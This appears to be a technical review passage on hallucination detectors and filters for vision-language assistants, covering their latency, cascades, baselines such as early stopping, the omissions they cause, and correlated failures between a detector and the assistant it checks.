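A method can reduce computation without reducing latency. *RVSD* (2026) is a decoding method that processes the image sparsely and runs an extra retrieval step only when the assistant is uncertain. It cut arithmetic by 15.6% and memory use by 2.2%, but answers took as long as before.

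### Why checking text is faster than writing it

An assistant must choose each token before it can start on the next, so a 64-token answer takes 64 passes through the network. Each pass moves all the model's weights from memory, about 14 GB for a 7B model at two bytes per weight. Moving the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

A detector that checks a finished answer can process all the tokens in parallel, in a single pass that loads the weights only once.

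*CAI* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B took 99.8 milliseconds to produce its first token and 36.0 milliseconds for each later one. The first step includes reading the whole image, which LLaVA-1.5 represents as 576 tokens, so reading took less than 0.2 milliseconds per token. A judge of similar size could therefore read the image and a short answer in about the time the assistant takes to write three tokens.

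This applies only if the judge returns a score or a single word. If it writes a 100-token explanation first, the explanation alone takes 3.6 seconds at the same speed.

### Why 30 candidates don't take 30 times as long

When an assistant writes several candidates in a batch, each pass produces the next token of every candidate. The processor loads the weights once for all of them, so loading takes less time per candidate. The gain shrinks as the batch grows, because the arithmetic eventually takes longer than the loading.

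Mañas and colleagues timed reward-guided decoding on one A100 GPU. It took 6.79 seconds per description with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.78 seconds with 30, compared with 1.35 seconds for ordinary decoding. With 30 candidates, the assistant wrote about 30 times as much text and took about 11 times as long, including scoring.

The extra candidates also brought diminishing returns. CHAIR_I fell from 15.05% to 5.76% with the first 5.4 seconds of extra waiting, but only to 4.53% with the next 8.0 seconds.

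Generating candidates in a batch shortens the wait, but the assistant still has to compute every candidate. On a busy server, 30 candidates for one user take up space in the batch that other users' requests could have filled.

Each candidate also needs memory for its cache, the stored results that save the model from reprocessing earlier text at every step. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token. Thirty candidates of 128 tokens each need about 2 GB if they share the image's part of the cache, and about 11 GB if each keeps its own copy.

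### A time formula for each design

Writing an answer of L tokens takes about W = a + gL, where a is the time to the first token and g is the time for each later token. Checking the answer takes time C.

| Design | Time to the finished answer |
|---|---|
| Filter after writing | W + C |
| Best-of-N, one candidate after another | N(W + C) |
| Best-of-N, in one batch | b_N·W + C_N |
| Sentence selection, m sentences with k candidates each | a + m(b_k·g·ℓ + C_k) |
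| Resampling whole answers until the detector accepts one | (W + C) / A on average |

Here b_N is how many times longer a batch of N answers takes than a single answer, and C_N is the time to check all N. A is the chance that the detector accepts an answer, and ℓ is the length of the longest candidate sentence.

A batch of candidates finishes only when the longest one does. Best-of-N waits once for the longest answer, while sentence selection waits for the longest candidate at every sentence and then runs a check each time. Sentence selection therefore usually takes longer with the same number of candidates, although it may need fewer to reach the same accuracy.

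With resampling, the number of tries is random. If the detector accepts 69% of answers, as in the earlier example, the average is 1 / 0.69 = 1.45 tries. If writing and checking an answer take 1.42 seconds together, the average wait is 2.1 seconds. But 31% of users need two or more tries and wait at least 2.8 seconds, and about 10% need three or more and wait at least 4.3 seconds. Limiting the number of tries caps the wait, but some users then get no accepted answer.

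Rewriting only a phrase makes each retry much shorter. REVERSE, the system in *Generate, but Verify*, goes back a few words at a time. At 36 milliseconds per token, a five-token phrase takes 0.18 seconds to rewrite, and 50 attempts, REVERSE's limit, would take 9 seconds. Reusing the cache avoids processing the image again, but the assistant has to reprocess its own text when REVERSE adds a hint to the request.

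### Showing words as they arrive

Chat assistants usually stream their answers, displaying each word as soon as the model writes it. At the speeds in *CAI*, the first word of a 64-token answer appears after 0.1 seconds and the last after 2.4 seconds.

A filter that checks the whole answer prevents streaming, because the user could otherwise read the sentence about the computer mouse before the filter deleted it. The first word therefore appears only after the full 2.4 seconds plus the time for the check. Best-of-N also prevents streaming, because the system must score every candidate before it can choose one.

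Other designs delay the text less:

- A probe that runs before writing has its score ready before the first word, so an accepted answer can stream normally.
- Reward-guided decoding never changes a sentence after choosing it, so the system can show one sentence at a time. In a five-sentence answer with 10 candidates per sentence, the first sentence would appear after about 1.4 seconds. CLIP-Guided Decoding keeps up to three partial answers, so it can show only the text they share.
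- *HalLoc* (2025) presents a detector that scores individual tokens while the assistant writes. An interface could use these scores to highlight doubtful words in text that is already on the screen.

The evidence filter of Han and colleagues could also run while the assistant is writing, although they tested it only on finished answers. It always keeps the first sentence and judges each later one using only the text up to that point, so generation could stop at the first rejected sentence. In their LLaVA-1.5 test, the assistant would then have generated about 2.4 sentences per description instead of 3.3, or roughly a quarter less text.

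### Measured times

All times in this table are for LLaVA-1.5 on one processor. "Ordinary" means the same assistant without the method, timed by the same researchers.

| Method | Source | Processor | Answer length | Ordinary | With the method | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGVCA, filter after writing | Han and colleagues | RTX 5090 | Up to 64 tokens | 0.95 s | 1.42 s | 15.3 GB, unchanged |
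| Reward-guided decoding, k = 10 | Mañas and colleagues | A100 | About 90–100 words | 1.35 s | 6.79 s | Not reported |
| Reward-guided decoding, k = 30 | Mañas and colleagues | A100 | About 90–100 words | 1.35 s | 14.78 s | Not reported |
| Woodpecker, rewriting after writing | Wan and colleagues | RTX 6000 Ada | Up to 128 tokens | 3.47 s | 10.68 s | 14.9 → 22.2 GB |

Scoring took 0.47 seconds per image, nearly all of EGVCA's extra time. That is half as long as generating the text took, which seems slow for a method that only scores existing text. In principle, EGVCA needs one pass with the photograph and one with the blank input. Running a separate pass for each sentence would explain the slow scoring, and a faster implementation may be possible.

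EGVCA needs no extra memory because the assistant does its own scoring. Woodpecker loads additional models and runs its stages one after another. It added 7.2 seconds per answer.

*Generate, but Verify* measures REVERSE's efficiency by counting corrections. The detector's check adds little time, so latency depends mainly on how many corrections an answer needs and how many attempts each one takes.

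*CAI* reports speeds that can be used to estimate the running time of a detector based on repeated sampling. A five-token answer takes about 0.3 seconds, so generating ten answers one after another takes nearly 3 seconds, though generating them in a batch would take much less. Comparing the meanings of the ten answers can then take up to 90 more model runs, which a small entailment model can do in batches. If a method alters the image, the model also has to process each altered copy.

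### Why times from different studies don't compare

Readers can't use the table to rank the methods by speed because the answer lengths, processors and software differ. Even ordinary decoding ranges from 0.95 to 3.47 seconds.

Dividing a method's running time by the time for ordinary decoding makes results from different papers only partly comparable. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) timed VCD, OPERA and HALC, three decoding methods that Han and colleagues and Wan and colleagues also tested on LLaVA-1.5. VCD compares the assistant's predictions for the original image and a distorted one. OPERA searches through several continuations and penalizes attention patterns associated with hallucination. HALC compares predictions from different views of the image.

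| Method | Han and colleagues, RTX 5090, up to 64 tokens | Wan and colleagues, RTX 6000 Ada, up to 128 tokens | Zhu and colleagues, A40, up to 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.95 s | 3.47 s | 3.1 s |
| VCD | 1.91 s (2.0×) | 6.97 s (2.0×) | 6.5 s (2.1×) |
| OPERA | 11.76 s (12.3×) | 24.70 s (7.1×) | 23.5 s (7.6×) |
| HALC | 43.07 s (45.2×) | 22.61 s (6.5×) | 20.1 s (6.5×) |

VCD takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding in all three studies, as expected, because it runs the assistant twice per token. HALC is slightly faster than OPERA in two studies but almost four times slower in the third, even though the answers there were shorter.

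The time a method takes per token also varies. OPERA took 1.9 times as long as ordinary decoding in *CAI* and 15.6 times as long in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026). In the latter, its time per token averaged 464 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 385. Operators should therefore time each method on the hardware and answer lengths they plan to use.

### Choosing a method under a two-second limit

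Suppose an assistant must finish within two seconds and takes 0.95 seconds to write a 64-token answer, based on the speed that Han and colleagues measured. The operator is considering a probe, a check after the answer is written, and best-of-8. For best-of-8, assume that checking one answer takes as long as EGVCA's scoring.

| Option | Estimated time | Fits? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before writing | About 0.95 s | Yes |
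| EGVCA after writing | 0.95 + 0.47 = 1.42 s | Yes |
| Best-of-8, one after another | 8 × 1.42 = 11.4 s | No |
| Best-of-8, in one batch | 0.95·b₈ + C₈ | Only with a fast batch |
| Best-of-8, on eight processors | About 1.42 s | Yes, with eight times the hardware |

If a batched check of all eight candidates takes 0.47 seconds, a 2-second limit leaves 1.53 seconds to write them, which is 1.6 times the 0.95 seconds needed to write one. Mañas and colleagues' method took five times as long with ten candidates as with one, but that included scoring and waiting after every sentence. A plain batch of eight would be faster, but the operator would have to measure whether it is fast enough.

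Longer answers change the choice of detector. At the same speed, a 128-token answer takes 1.9 seconds to generate, which leaves time for the probe but not for EGVCA.

The probe and EGVCA, the two options that fit comfortably on one processor, both lose correct content. In the earlier example based on Molmo-7B, 85 of the probe's 185 refusals replaced good answers, and EGVCA removed more than half of the sentences in its main test. The probe is better suited to short questions, and EGVCA to descriptions.

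These estimates are averages, but the limit applies to every request. With ten candidates per sentence, reward-guided decoding averaged 6.79 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.93, so many answers took much longer than average. Waiting for a free processor adds delay. The operator also has to decide what to do if the check is still running after two seconds, such as showing the unchecked answer with a warning or refusing to answer.

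### Cascades

A cascade uses a cheap detector to decide which answers need an expensive check. If the cheap detector takes c₁ seconds, the expensive check takes c₂ and a share q of answers go on to the second stage, then:

Expected checking time = c₁ + q·c₂

This is faster than giving every answer the expensive check if c₁ is less than (1 − q)·c₂.

Suppose Woodpecker is the second stage, with c₂ = 7.21 seconds, and the first stage is a probe that takes almost no time. The probe flags 185 of every 1,000 answers, as in the earlier example based on Molmo-7B. The average time to the finished answer is then:

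3.47 + 0.185 × 7.21 = 4.80 seconds

Checking every answer would take 10.68 seconds per answer. The cascade reduces the average wait to 4.80 seconds, with about 81% of users waiting 3.47 seconds and the rest waiting 10.68. It saves computation but doesn't shorten the longest wait, so it wouldn't help an assistant with a strict time limit.

Errors that the first stage misses never reach the second. In the same example, 125 of the 1,000 answers contain a hallucination and the probe flags 100 of them. If the second stage corrected 90% of those, 90 would be fixed and 35 would remain. A stricter probe that flagged half of all answers and caught 95% of the hallucinations would raise the share corrected from 72% to about 86%, but the average time would rise to 7.1 seconds.

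A false alarm in the first stage usually only adds latency. The probe flags 85 of the 875 good answers, so if the second stage wrongly changed 10% of the good answers it checked, it would damage fewer than 9. Checking every answer would damage about 88. This assumes that the second stage is no more likely to be wrong about good answers the probe has flagged than about other good answers, which may not hold for difficult images.

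Some decoding methods apply the same principle within an answer, doing extra computation only where it is needed. *RVSD* does this with its retrieval step, whereas two methods in the same test that run an extra pass for every token more than doubled the running time. REVERSE also corrects only where its detector finds a problem, but that still meant correcting its output on 63% of AMBER images.

A probe that runs before the assistant starts writing can save even more computation. If the system refuses a risky request or sends it straight to a stronger model, the first assistant doesn't write an answer that the user won't see.

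### Commercial grounding checks and images

An operator can also buy a detector as a service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a "contextual grounding check" for hallucinations in Bedrock Guardrails, its service for screening model inputs and outputs. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check requires a reference source and the user's query. Its supported uses include summarization, paraphrasing and question answering.

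Bedrock Guardrails accepts images so that it can filter harmful content. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) describes filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. It lists the grounding check as a separate feature. The image filters are therefore not designed to block a description that mentions a computer mouse that isn't in the image.

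AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock* accepts either an image or text for evaluation, but not every check necessarily uses the image. An operator would need to test the grounding check on answers with known visual errors before assuming that it compares an answer with a photograph.

One workaround is to give the grounding check a written description of the image as its reference. For a scanned invoice, text from optical character recognition (OCR) software might work well. For a photograph, another model would probably have to write the description, which adds latency. If the description left out a white cup that is in the photograph, the check could flag a correct claim about the cup. The check could also accept an assistant's false claim about a mouse if the description made the same mistake.

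## How filtering changes the errors that remain

A filter can lower an assistant's hallucination score by recognizing false claims or simply by removing text. Suppose an answer has five sentences and each has an independent 10% chance of being false. About 41% of these answers contain an error (1 − 0.9⁵). If a filter deletes three sentences at random, only 19% do (1 − 0.9²), even though each remaining sentence is as likely to be false as before. CHAIR_S would fall by more than half even though the filter can't tell true sentences from false ones. Deleting from the end of the answer, where errors are often more common, would lower CHAIR_I too.

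To find out what a detector contributes, researchers therefore have to compare the filtered answers with answers shortened without one.

### Fewer errors and fewer details

People who train assistants ran into this problem early. *Less is More* (2024) reduced hallucination about 23% by leaving out the 20% of training examples that most weakened a model's ability to end its answer. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, warn that a model trained to lower CHAIR can learn to name fewer objects, so they also reward recall. In one of their examples, the original caption described a skier passing orange flags and added four invented details, such as a chairlift. The trained model still dropped the flags along with the invented details.

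Fazli and colleagues compared hallucination with informativeness for six methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. All six methods change how the assistant chooses its tokens rather than filtering its output with a detector. Lower hallucination went together with less informative descriptions. CHAIR_S and object recall had a correlation of 0.73, and on AMBER, Cover and the share of answers with a hallucination had a correlation of 0.70. VCD and M3ID made descriptions fuller, which added both real and false objects, while AFTER and AGLA reduced both. CAAC and CEI lowered hallucination on CHAIR without losing recall, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

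The six methods also tended to hurt performance on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that require the image. Of 18 combinations of method and model, only two improved the perception of fine detail by more than one point. A filter that deletes finished text shouldn't have this side effect, because it doesn't change the assistant's token probabilities. But it can't raise recall either, so the important measure is how many real objects it removes for each false one.

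A shared length limit does not by itself make a comparison fair, because one system may still write shorter captions. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a change to the assistant's attention that cut captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall from 78% to 70%. With both versions limited to 64 tokens, the altered model still had a lower CHAIR_S (21.5% against 28.0%), but it also wrote shorter captions.

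### Comparing with an answer that stops earlier

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) developed a stricter test and applied it to four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained to prefer accurate answers. These models were trained rather than filtered, but the test would work for filters too.

The test makes the original model stop earlier by adding a constant b to the raw score of the token that ends the answer. Under greedy decoding, this cuts the caption at the first point where the end token scores at least as high as every other token, and leaves the words before it unchanged. If the log-probability of ending after the laptop sentence is −2.5 and that of the best alternative is −0.3, b must be at least 2.2 to end the caption there. Because the earlier words don't change, one set of saved captions is enough to calculate the result for every positive b.

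Lee raised b until the original model mentioned the same share of real objects as the trained model, then compared their hallucination rates:

Share of gain from stopping = (CHAIR_I of original − CHAIR_I of original stopped early) / (CHAIR_I of original − CHAIR_I of trained model)

The table shows the results on 500 COCO photographs. The fourth model, HA-DPO, improved too little for a reliable share.

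| Model | CHAIR_I | Object recall | Words | CHAIR_I of original stopped at equal recall | Share of gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 7.6% | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 6.3% | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 6.8% | 86% |

Stopping earlier reproduced most of the improvement. On another 500 COCO photographs, it reproduced 58%, 61% and 74% of the improvement. RLAIF-V did better on AMBER, where stopping earlier reproduced only 20% of its gain because its Cover had fallen by just 1.8 points. At least some of its training therefore seems to have improved accuracy rather than just reducing detail.

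A comparison at equal length would not have shown most of this. When Lee matched the number of words instead of recall, stopping reproduced only 0% to 22% of the gain. The trained models still wrote long captions but named about 2.1 kinds of COCO object per caption, compared with 3.2 for the original model.

The lost objects were mostly ones that the original model mentioned late. The three models in the table dropped 3% to 7% of the real object types from the first third of the original model's list, but 36% to 51% of those from the last third. Making the models write longer captions recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall on COCO, because 94% to 96% of the extra object mentions repeated something already in the caption.

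### A real filter against a blind cut

The claim-admission filter EGVCA cut LLaVA-1.5's captions to an average of 1.46 sentences and their CHAIR_S to 10.87%. A similar test can be applied to this detector because Han and colleagues also measured how often each sentence of the uncut captions was wrong.

| Position in caption | Object-naming sentences with a false object | Object mentions that are false |
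|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 6.67% | 4.12% |
| Second | 10.47% | 6.81% |
| Third | 13.60% | 9.74% |
| Fourth or later | 19.90% | 17.92% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of what a blind cut to the same average length would achieve. The blind cut keeps the first sentence of every caption and the second sentence of a random 46%. Assume that every sentence names an object and that errors in different sentences are independent. A one-sentence caption then has a 6.67% chance of containing a false object, and a two-sentence caption has a 16.4% chance:

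CHAIR_S ≈ 0.54 × 6.67% + 0.46 × 16.4% ≈ 11%

That is almost the same as the filter's 10.87%.

This estimate of the blind cut's CHAIR_S is probably too high. The same calculation for uncut captions gives about 33%, well above the measured 21.93%, because some sentences name no objects and errors tend to occur in the same captions. If false first and second sentences fell in the same captions as often as possible, the blind cut's CHAIR_S would be about 8.4%, better than the filter's. The filter's score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

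A second comparison, using CHAIR_I, doesn't depend on whether errors are independent. If each sentence mentions the same number of objects, the blind cut leaves (4.12 + 0.46 × 6.81) / 1.46 = 5.0% of object mentions false, while the filter left 5.77%. The same calculation gives 8.0% for uncut captions, against a measured 7.07%, so it also overestimates slightly.

Neither estimate shows any benefit from the detector. The filter might still keep more real objects than a blind cut of the same length, but Han and colleagues don't report recall. Their 1,500 saved captions would be enough to check this.

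Cutting off the end of a caption without checking it for errors would probably work less well on newer assistants. In captions from the ten models that Saito and colleagues studied, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences and less common after the sixth, where the text was often general closing remarks. Unless the cut came right after the first sentence, it would keep some or all of the sentences where errors were most common.

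Detectors also have trouble with these captions. Saito and colleagues scored every sentence with Llama-4, an open model, and kept the top 20%. For GPT-4o's captions, this lowered the share of sentences with an error from 8.2% to 5.0% but removed four fifths of the sentences. Some of that gain may come from sentence position, because the judges tended to give early sentences higher scores whether or not they were correct, even though they saw each sentence on its own. Errors near the start of a caption are therefore more likely to pass a filter based on such a judge.

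### Removing objects instead of sentences

Deleting only the false object loses less text than cutting the rest of the caption. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to score each object word from the assistant's attention to the image, its token scores, the word's position and how often the caption has mentioned the object. GPT-5 then edits the caption to remove the flagged objects. The table shows results for greedy decoding on 500 COCO photographs.

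| Assistant | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% → 17.6% | 15.2% → 5.2% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6% → 74.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | 8.7% → 5.1% | 74.5% → 75.7% |

Zohrabi and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't sacrifice caption quality, but if precision rises while F1 stays level, recall must have fallen. For example, F1 remains about 75% if precision rises from 74% to 90% and recall falls from 76% to 64%. Lee's trained models also had much lower hallucination rates, lower recall and little change in F1.

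The losses may still be modest, since the probe accepted 95.8% of correct object mentions in a separate detection test on LLaVA-1.5. A comparison with early stopping at equal recall would show how much of the improvement comes from detection.

The probe relies heavily on cues that don't come from the image. Without position and repetition, the filter lowered CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 only to 37.4%, compared with 17.6% for the full version. Without the detailed attention features, it still reached 20.0%. Position and repetition are useful cues because invented objects tend to appear late and only once, but real objects can too. In the hypothetical photograph of the cat and the laptop, the filter would be more likely to delete a correct mention of the clock in the last sentence than a mention of the cat. Zohrabi and colleagues don't report F1 for the reduced versions, so some of them may have had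 a higher CHAIR_S partly because they deleted fewer objects.

### Omissions

When a filter wrongly deletes a correct mention of a white cup, the user can't see that anything was removed. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) argues that omissions and invented objects have different causes. According to the paper, an assistant may omit an object it recognizes because it isn't confident enough to mention it, whereas it invents objects because it has learned to associate things that often appear together. A filter for invented objects doesn't fix omissions and can add more.

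*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts both kinds of error in the same descriptions. Its judge, Gemini-3-Pro, compares each description with a human-written one, lists the differences and checks the disputed claims against the image. The researchers used similar comparisons to train Qwen3-VL-32B, with adjustable penalties for serious errors, and tested the trained models on 160 images.

| Penalty for serious errors | Hallucinations per description | Missing facts per description |
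|---|---|---|
| Same as for minor errors | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| Moderately higher | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Much higher | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Descriptions with fewer hallucinations also left out more facts. The highest penalty removed 0.86 hallucinations per description and added 0.43 missing facts, or one omission for every two hallucinations avoided. Training on a single overall score for each description also reduced hallucinations, but it increased missing facts much more. Counting both hallucinations and missing facts would also be informative for a detector filter, because its threshold acts similarly to the penalty.

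Omissions are harder to measure than hallucinations. When GPT-5.2 repeated the judging, its counts had a rank correlation of 0.54 with Gemini's for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts. Gemini found 0.80 missing facts per description with the human description and 0.44 without it. A judge that sees only the image and the filtered answer would therefore overlook many of the filter's omissions.

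### Vaguer wording

An answer can also become safer by becoming less precise. For example, reward-guided decoding turned frisbees into "circular objects", and re-ranking favored vague commentary. CHAIR doesn't penalize this, and object recall penalizes it only if the vaguer wording no longer names the object.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, propose a measure that could detect the loss. They use CLIP to compare a description with 5,000 photographs and record where the photograph it describes ranks. A rank of 1 means the description fits its own photograph better than any other, and vaguer descriptions tend to give higher numbers.

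One test of the measure used COCO captions that GPT-4o-mini had lengthened in two ways. Captions with details added from other people's descriptions had an average rank of 12, compared with 27 for the short originals and 34 for captions padded with extra words. People also preferred the detailed captions to padded ones of similar length, so the measure reflects something that readers value.

The way a system shortens its text also affects how specific the text is. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible made its descriptions slightly more specific, while a limit of 200 characters made them less specific than the concise ones. A filter that cuts the end of a caption may act more like the character limit, since the assistant can't put the important details first.

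Errors can change the rank as well as specificity. Adding a false detail to 37 accurate captions worsened the average rank from 17 to 31. A filter that removed both false and true details could therefore leave the rank unchanged. Researchers would need to measure specificity on claims that people have already checked, or report it next to a separate count of errors. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens at once, so long descriptions don't fit.

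### Attributes, counts and relations

A filter changes the mix of errors if its detector finds some kinds more reliably than others. The table uses invented detection rates to show the effect on 100 errors.

| Kind of error | Before filtering | Share caught | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 60 | 80% | 12 |
| Color | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Count | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 60% | 40 |

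Wrong counts grow from 20% of the errors to 45%, even though the filter removed two of them, because total errors fell by 60%. An evaluation that checked only objects would show an 80% reduction.

Saito and colleagues found that attribute errors were the most common kind for many of the captioning models. Judges were worst at recognizing wrong counts and wrong directions, such as saying that a person faces left when the person faces right. Wrong counts and directions are therefore likely to make up a larger share of the errors after filtering than before.

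A filter with a statistical guarantee can have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues' filter withheld every claim about counts and colors, including the correct ones.

The effect on correct attributes and counts also needs measuring. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* tests, training on an overall score without a reference description lowered F1 from 44.1% to 31.1% for counts, from 71.0% to 67.8% for colors and from 57.9% to 55.6% for spatial relations. The drop was largest for counts, perhaps because the model learned to avoid giving them. These results come from a trained model, and a filter could change the mix of errors differently. Han and colleagues' caption scores don't separate these types, and neither Fazli and colleagues nor Lee tested attributes or relations.

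### Questions with a false premise

Suppose the user asks what color the dog's collar is, but the photograph contains only a cat. The assistant answers "The collar is red." Deleting that sentence removes the false color but doesn't tell the user that there is no dog. A refusal that expresses only uncertainty has the same problem, because the user may conclude that the collar is just hard to see. A re-ranker can return "There is no dog in the photograph" only if the candidates include that answer.

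An evaluation should therefore record whether the system corrects the false premise, withholds an answer, or accepts the premise. Han and colleagues' tests contain no questions with false premises. The closest evidence comes from REVERSE, which became more accurate on questions that couldn't be answered from the image but less accurate on difficult questions that could. Its assistant was specially trained and rewrote its answers, so the result doesn't show what deletion alone would do.

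### Likely but absent objects

POPE's adversarial questions, such as one about a mouse beside a laptop, test for the kind of error that an assistant's learned associations make most likely. On POPE, EGVCA adjusts the yes/no decision instead of cutting text.

Han and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for each question type. Because half of POPE's questions are about real objects, these two numbers also reveal how often the assistant said "yes". With accuracy A and F1 as fractions:

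Real objects confirmed, r = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

Absent objects wrongly confirmed = r + 1 − 2A

The last two columns of the table use these formulas for LLaVA-1.5.

| Question type | Accuracy | Real objects confirmed | Absent objects wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.2% → 90.4% | 77% → 87% | 2% → 6% |
| Popular | 85.8% → 87.6% | 77% → 87% | 5% → 11% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% → 81.0% | 77% → 86% | 10% → 24% |

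The adjustment made LLaVA-1.5 say "yes" more often. It recognized more real objects, but it also hallucinated more than twice as often on every type of question. Accuracy rose on the random and popular questions, because the extra correct answers outnumbered the new errors, but fell on the adversarial questions.

This differs from the effect on captions, where the same method made the assistant say less. The effect also varies between assistants. For MiniGPT-4, wrong confirmations on adversarial questions rose from 28% to 46%. For mPLUG-Owl2, they fell from 26% to 23% with almost no loss of real objects, so the method did make that assistant better at telling present objects from absent ones.

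A change in how often a model answers "yes" can explain much of a change in its POPE accuracy. Lee adjusted the original LLaVA-1.5 to answer "yes" as often as each trained model. Its accuracy was then within 0.8 points of that trained model's on every question type. Applying the same control to EGVCA would show whether LLaVA-1.5 gained anything beyond a greater tendency to answer "yes".

POPE can also test filtered descriptions. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) gives GPT-4o a caption and has it answer POPE questions from the text. If an operator did this before and after filtering, the adversarial questions would show whether the filter removed mentions of likely but absent objects, and the questions about real objects would show whether it also removed correct mentions. Han and colleagues' POPE results don't show this because they tested answers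 to direct yes/no questions.

### What a fair report should include

*Beyond Truncation* (2026), which studies text-only models, sets a useful rule for methods that shorten answers. A method must retain more content than the start of the original answer cut to exactly the same length, compared prompt by prompt. Methods that delete parts of an answer must also be compared with random deletion of the same amount of text. Tests of hallucination filters should compare false claims as well as retained content.

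Together with Lee's test at equal recall, this suggests what a report on a filter should contain:

- **Both kinds of error:** the number of hallucinations and of missing facts per answer, before and after filtering, on the same images.
- **Retained content:** object recall, the share of claims kept, answer length, and the share of answers that are empty or refused.
- **Comparisons without a detector:** the same answers stopped at equal recall, cut to equal length, and shortened by random deletion.
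- **Errors by position:** the error rate of each sentence before filtering, and where the surviving errors occur.
- **Errors by type:** separate counts for objects, attributes, numbers, relations and text in the image, with the number of correct claims of each type that the filter removed.
- **Yes/no answers:** the share of real objects confirmed and of absent objects wrongly confirmed, separately for random, popular and adversarial questions.
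- **False premises:** how often the system corrects the user, withholds an answer or accepts the premise.
- **Specificity:** how much precise detail the correct claims still contain.

The report should give these figures at several thresholds, because a filter might do better than early stopping when it removes a little text but worse when it removes a lot. Most of the comparisons can reuse saved answers. The main expense is having people check missing facts, attributes and counts, since COCO's object labels don't cover them.

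## When the detector and the assistant fail together

A detector can catch 80% of the errors in a test and still remove a much smaller share of an assistant's own errors if the two fail on the same images.

Suppose four fifths of an operator's images are clear and one fifth are hard, perhaps because they are dark or crowded. The detector catches 95% of false claims about clear images and 20% of those about hard ones. A researcher who planted false claims evenly across the images would measure a detection rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. But if 80 of every 100 errors that the assistant makes are about hard images, the result is different:

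| | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about clear images | 19 | 1 |
| Errors about hard images | 16 | 64 |

The detector now catches only 35 of the 100 errors. According to *HalluWord*, benchmarks that use planted errors include HalLoc and part of MHALO, and these errors may be distributed differently from a model's own. Re-ranking many candidates can make the problem worse, because it favors errors to which the detector gives good scores.

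### The same image encoder

LLaVA-1.5 and many other open assistants use CLIP's image encoder, as does any detector based on CLIPScore. If the encoder turns two different pictures into nearly the same numbers, both the assistant and the detector will struggle to tell them apart.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) demonstrated the problem for assistants. The researchers looked for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, encoded very differently (below 0.6). They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that, but the other models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, scored below it. People answered 95.7% of the questions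 correctly.

The questions covered nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. Patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Larger CLIP models improved on only two of the nine. A CLIP-based detector would therefore probably miss many of an assistant's errors about orientation, such as which way a dog faces.

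The researchers chose these pairs because CLIP confuses them, so the test doesn't show how often the encoder is to blame on ordinary images. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for questions about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When an assistant answered wrongly, the researchers checked whether its internal image features pointed to the correct word, such as "red", more strongly than to the alternatives. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

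A detector with the same encoder could therefore catch many of these errors if it used the features better. CLIP-Guided Decoding, for example, reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations even when it used the assistant's own CLIP model. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) likewise reports that changing the decoding helped LLaVA-1.5 about as much as adding a second encoder.

### Similar training

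Two models with different encoders can still make the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families, where models in a family share training data and architecture. On one large set of image questions, the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The 17 models provided about as much independent information as three. Some of this correlation probably comes from questions that are hard for any model rather than from similar training.

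*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three leading models in pairs. Both models were wrong on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the two models in a pair make the same number of errors, about half of each model's errors are shared.

These figures measure how models answer questions, not how well they check answers. If a second model gives a different wrong answer, the disagreement can still trigger a flag. The worst case is when both give the same wrong answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six examples in which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. The examples were selected for that reason, so they don't show how common such cases are.

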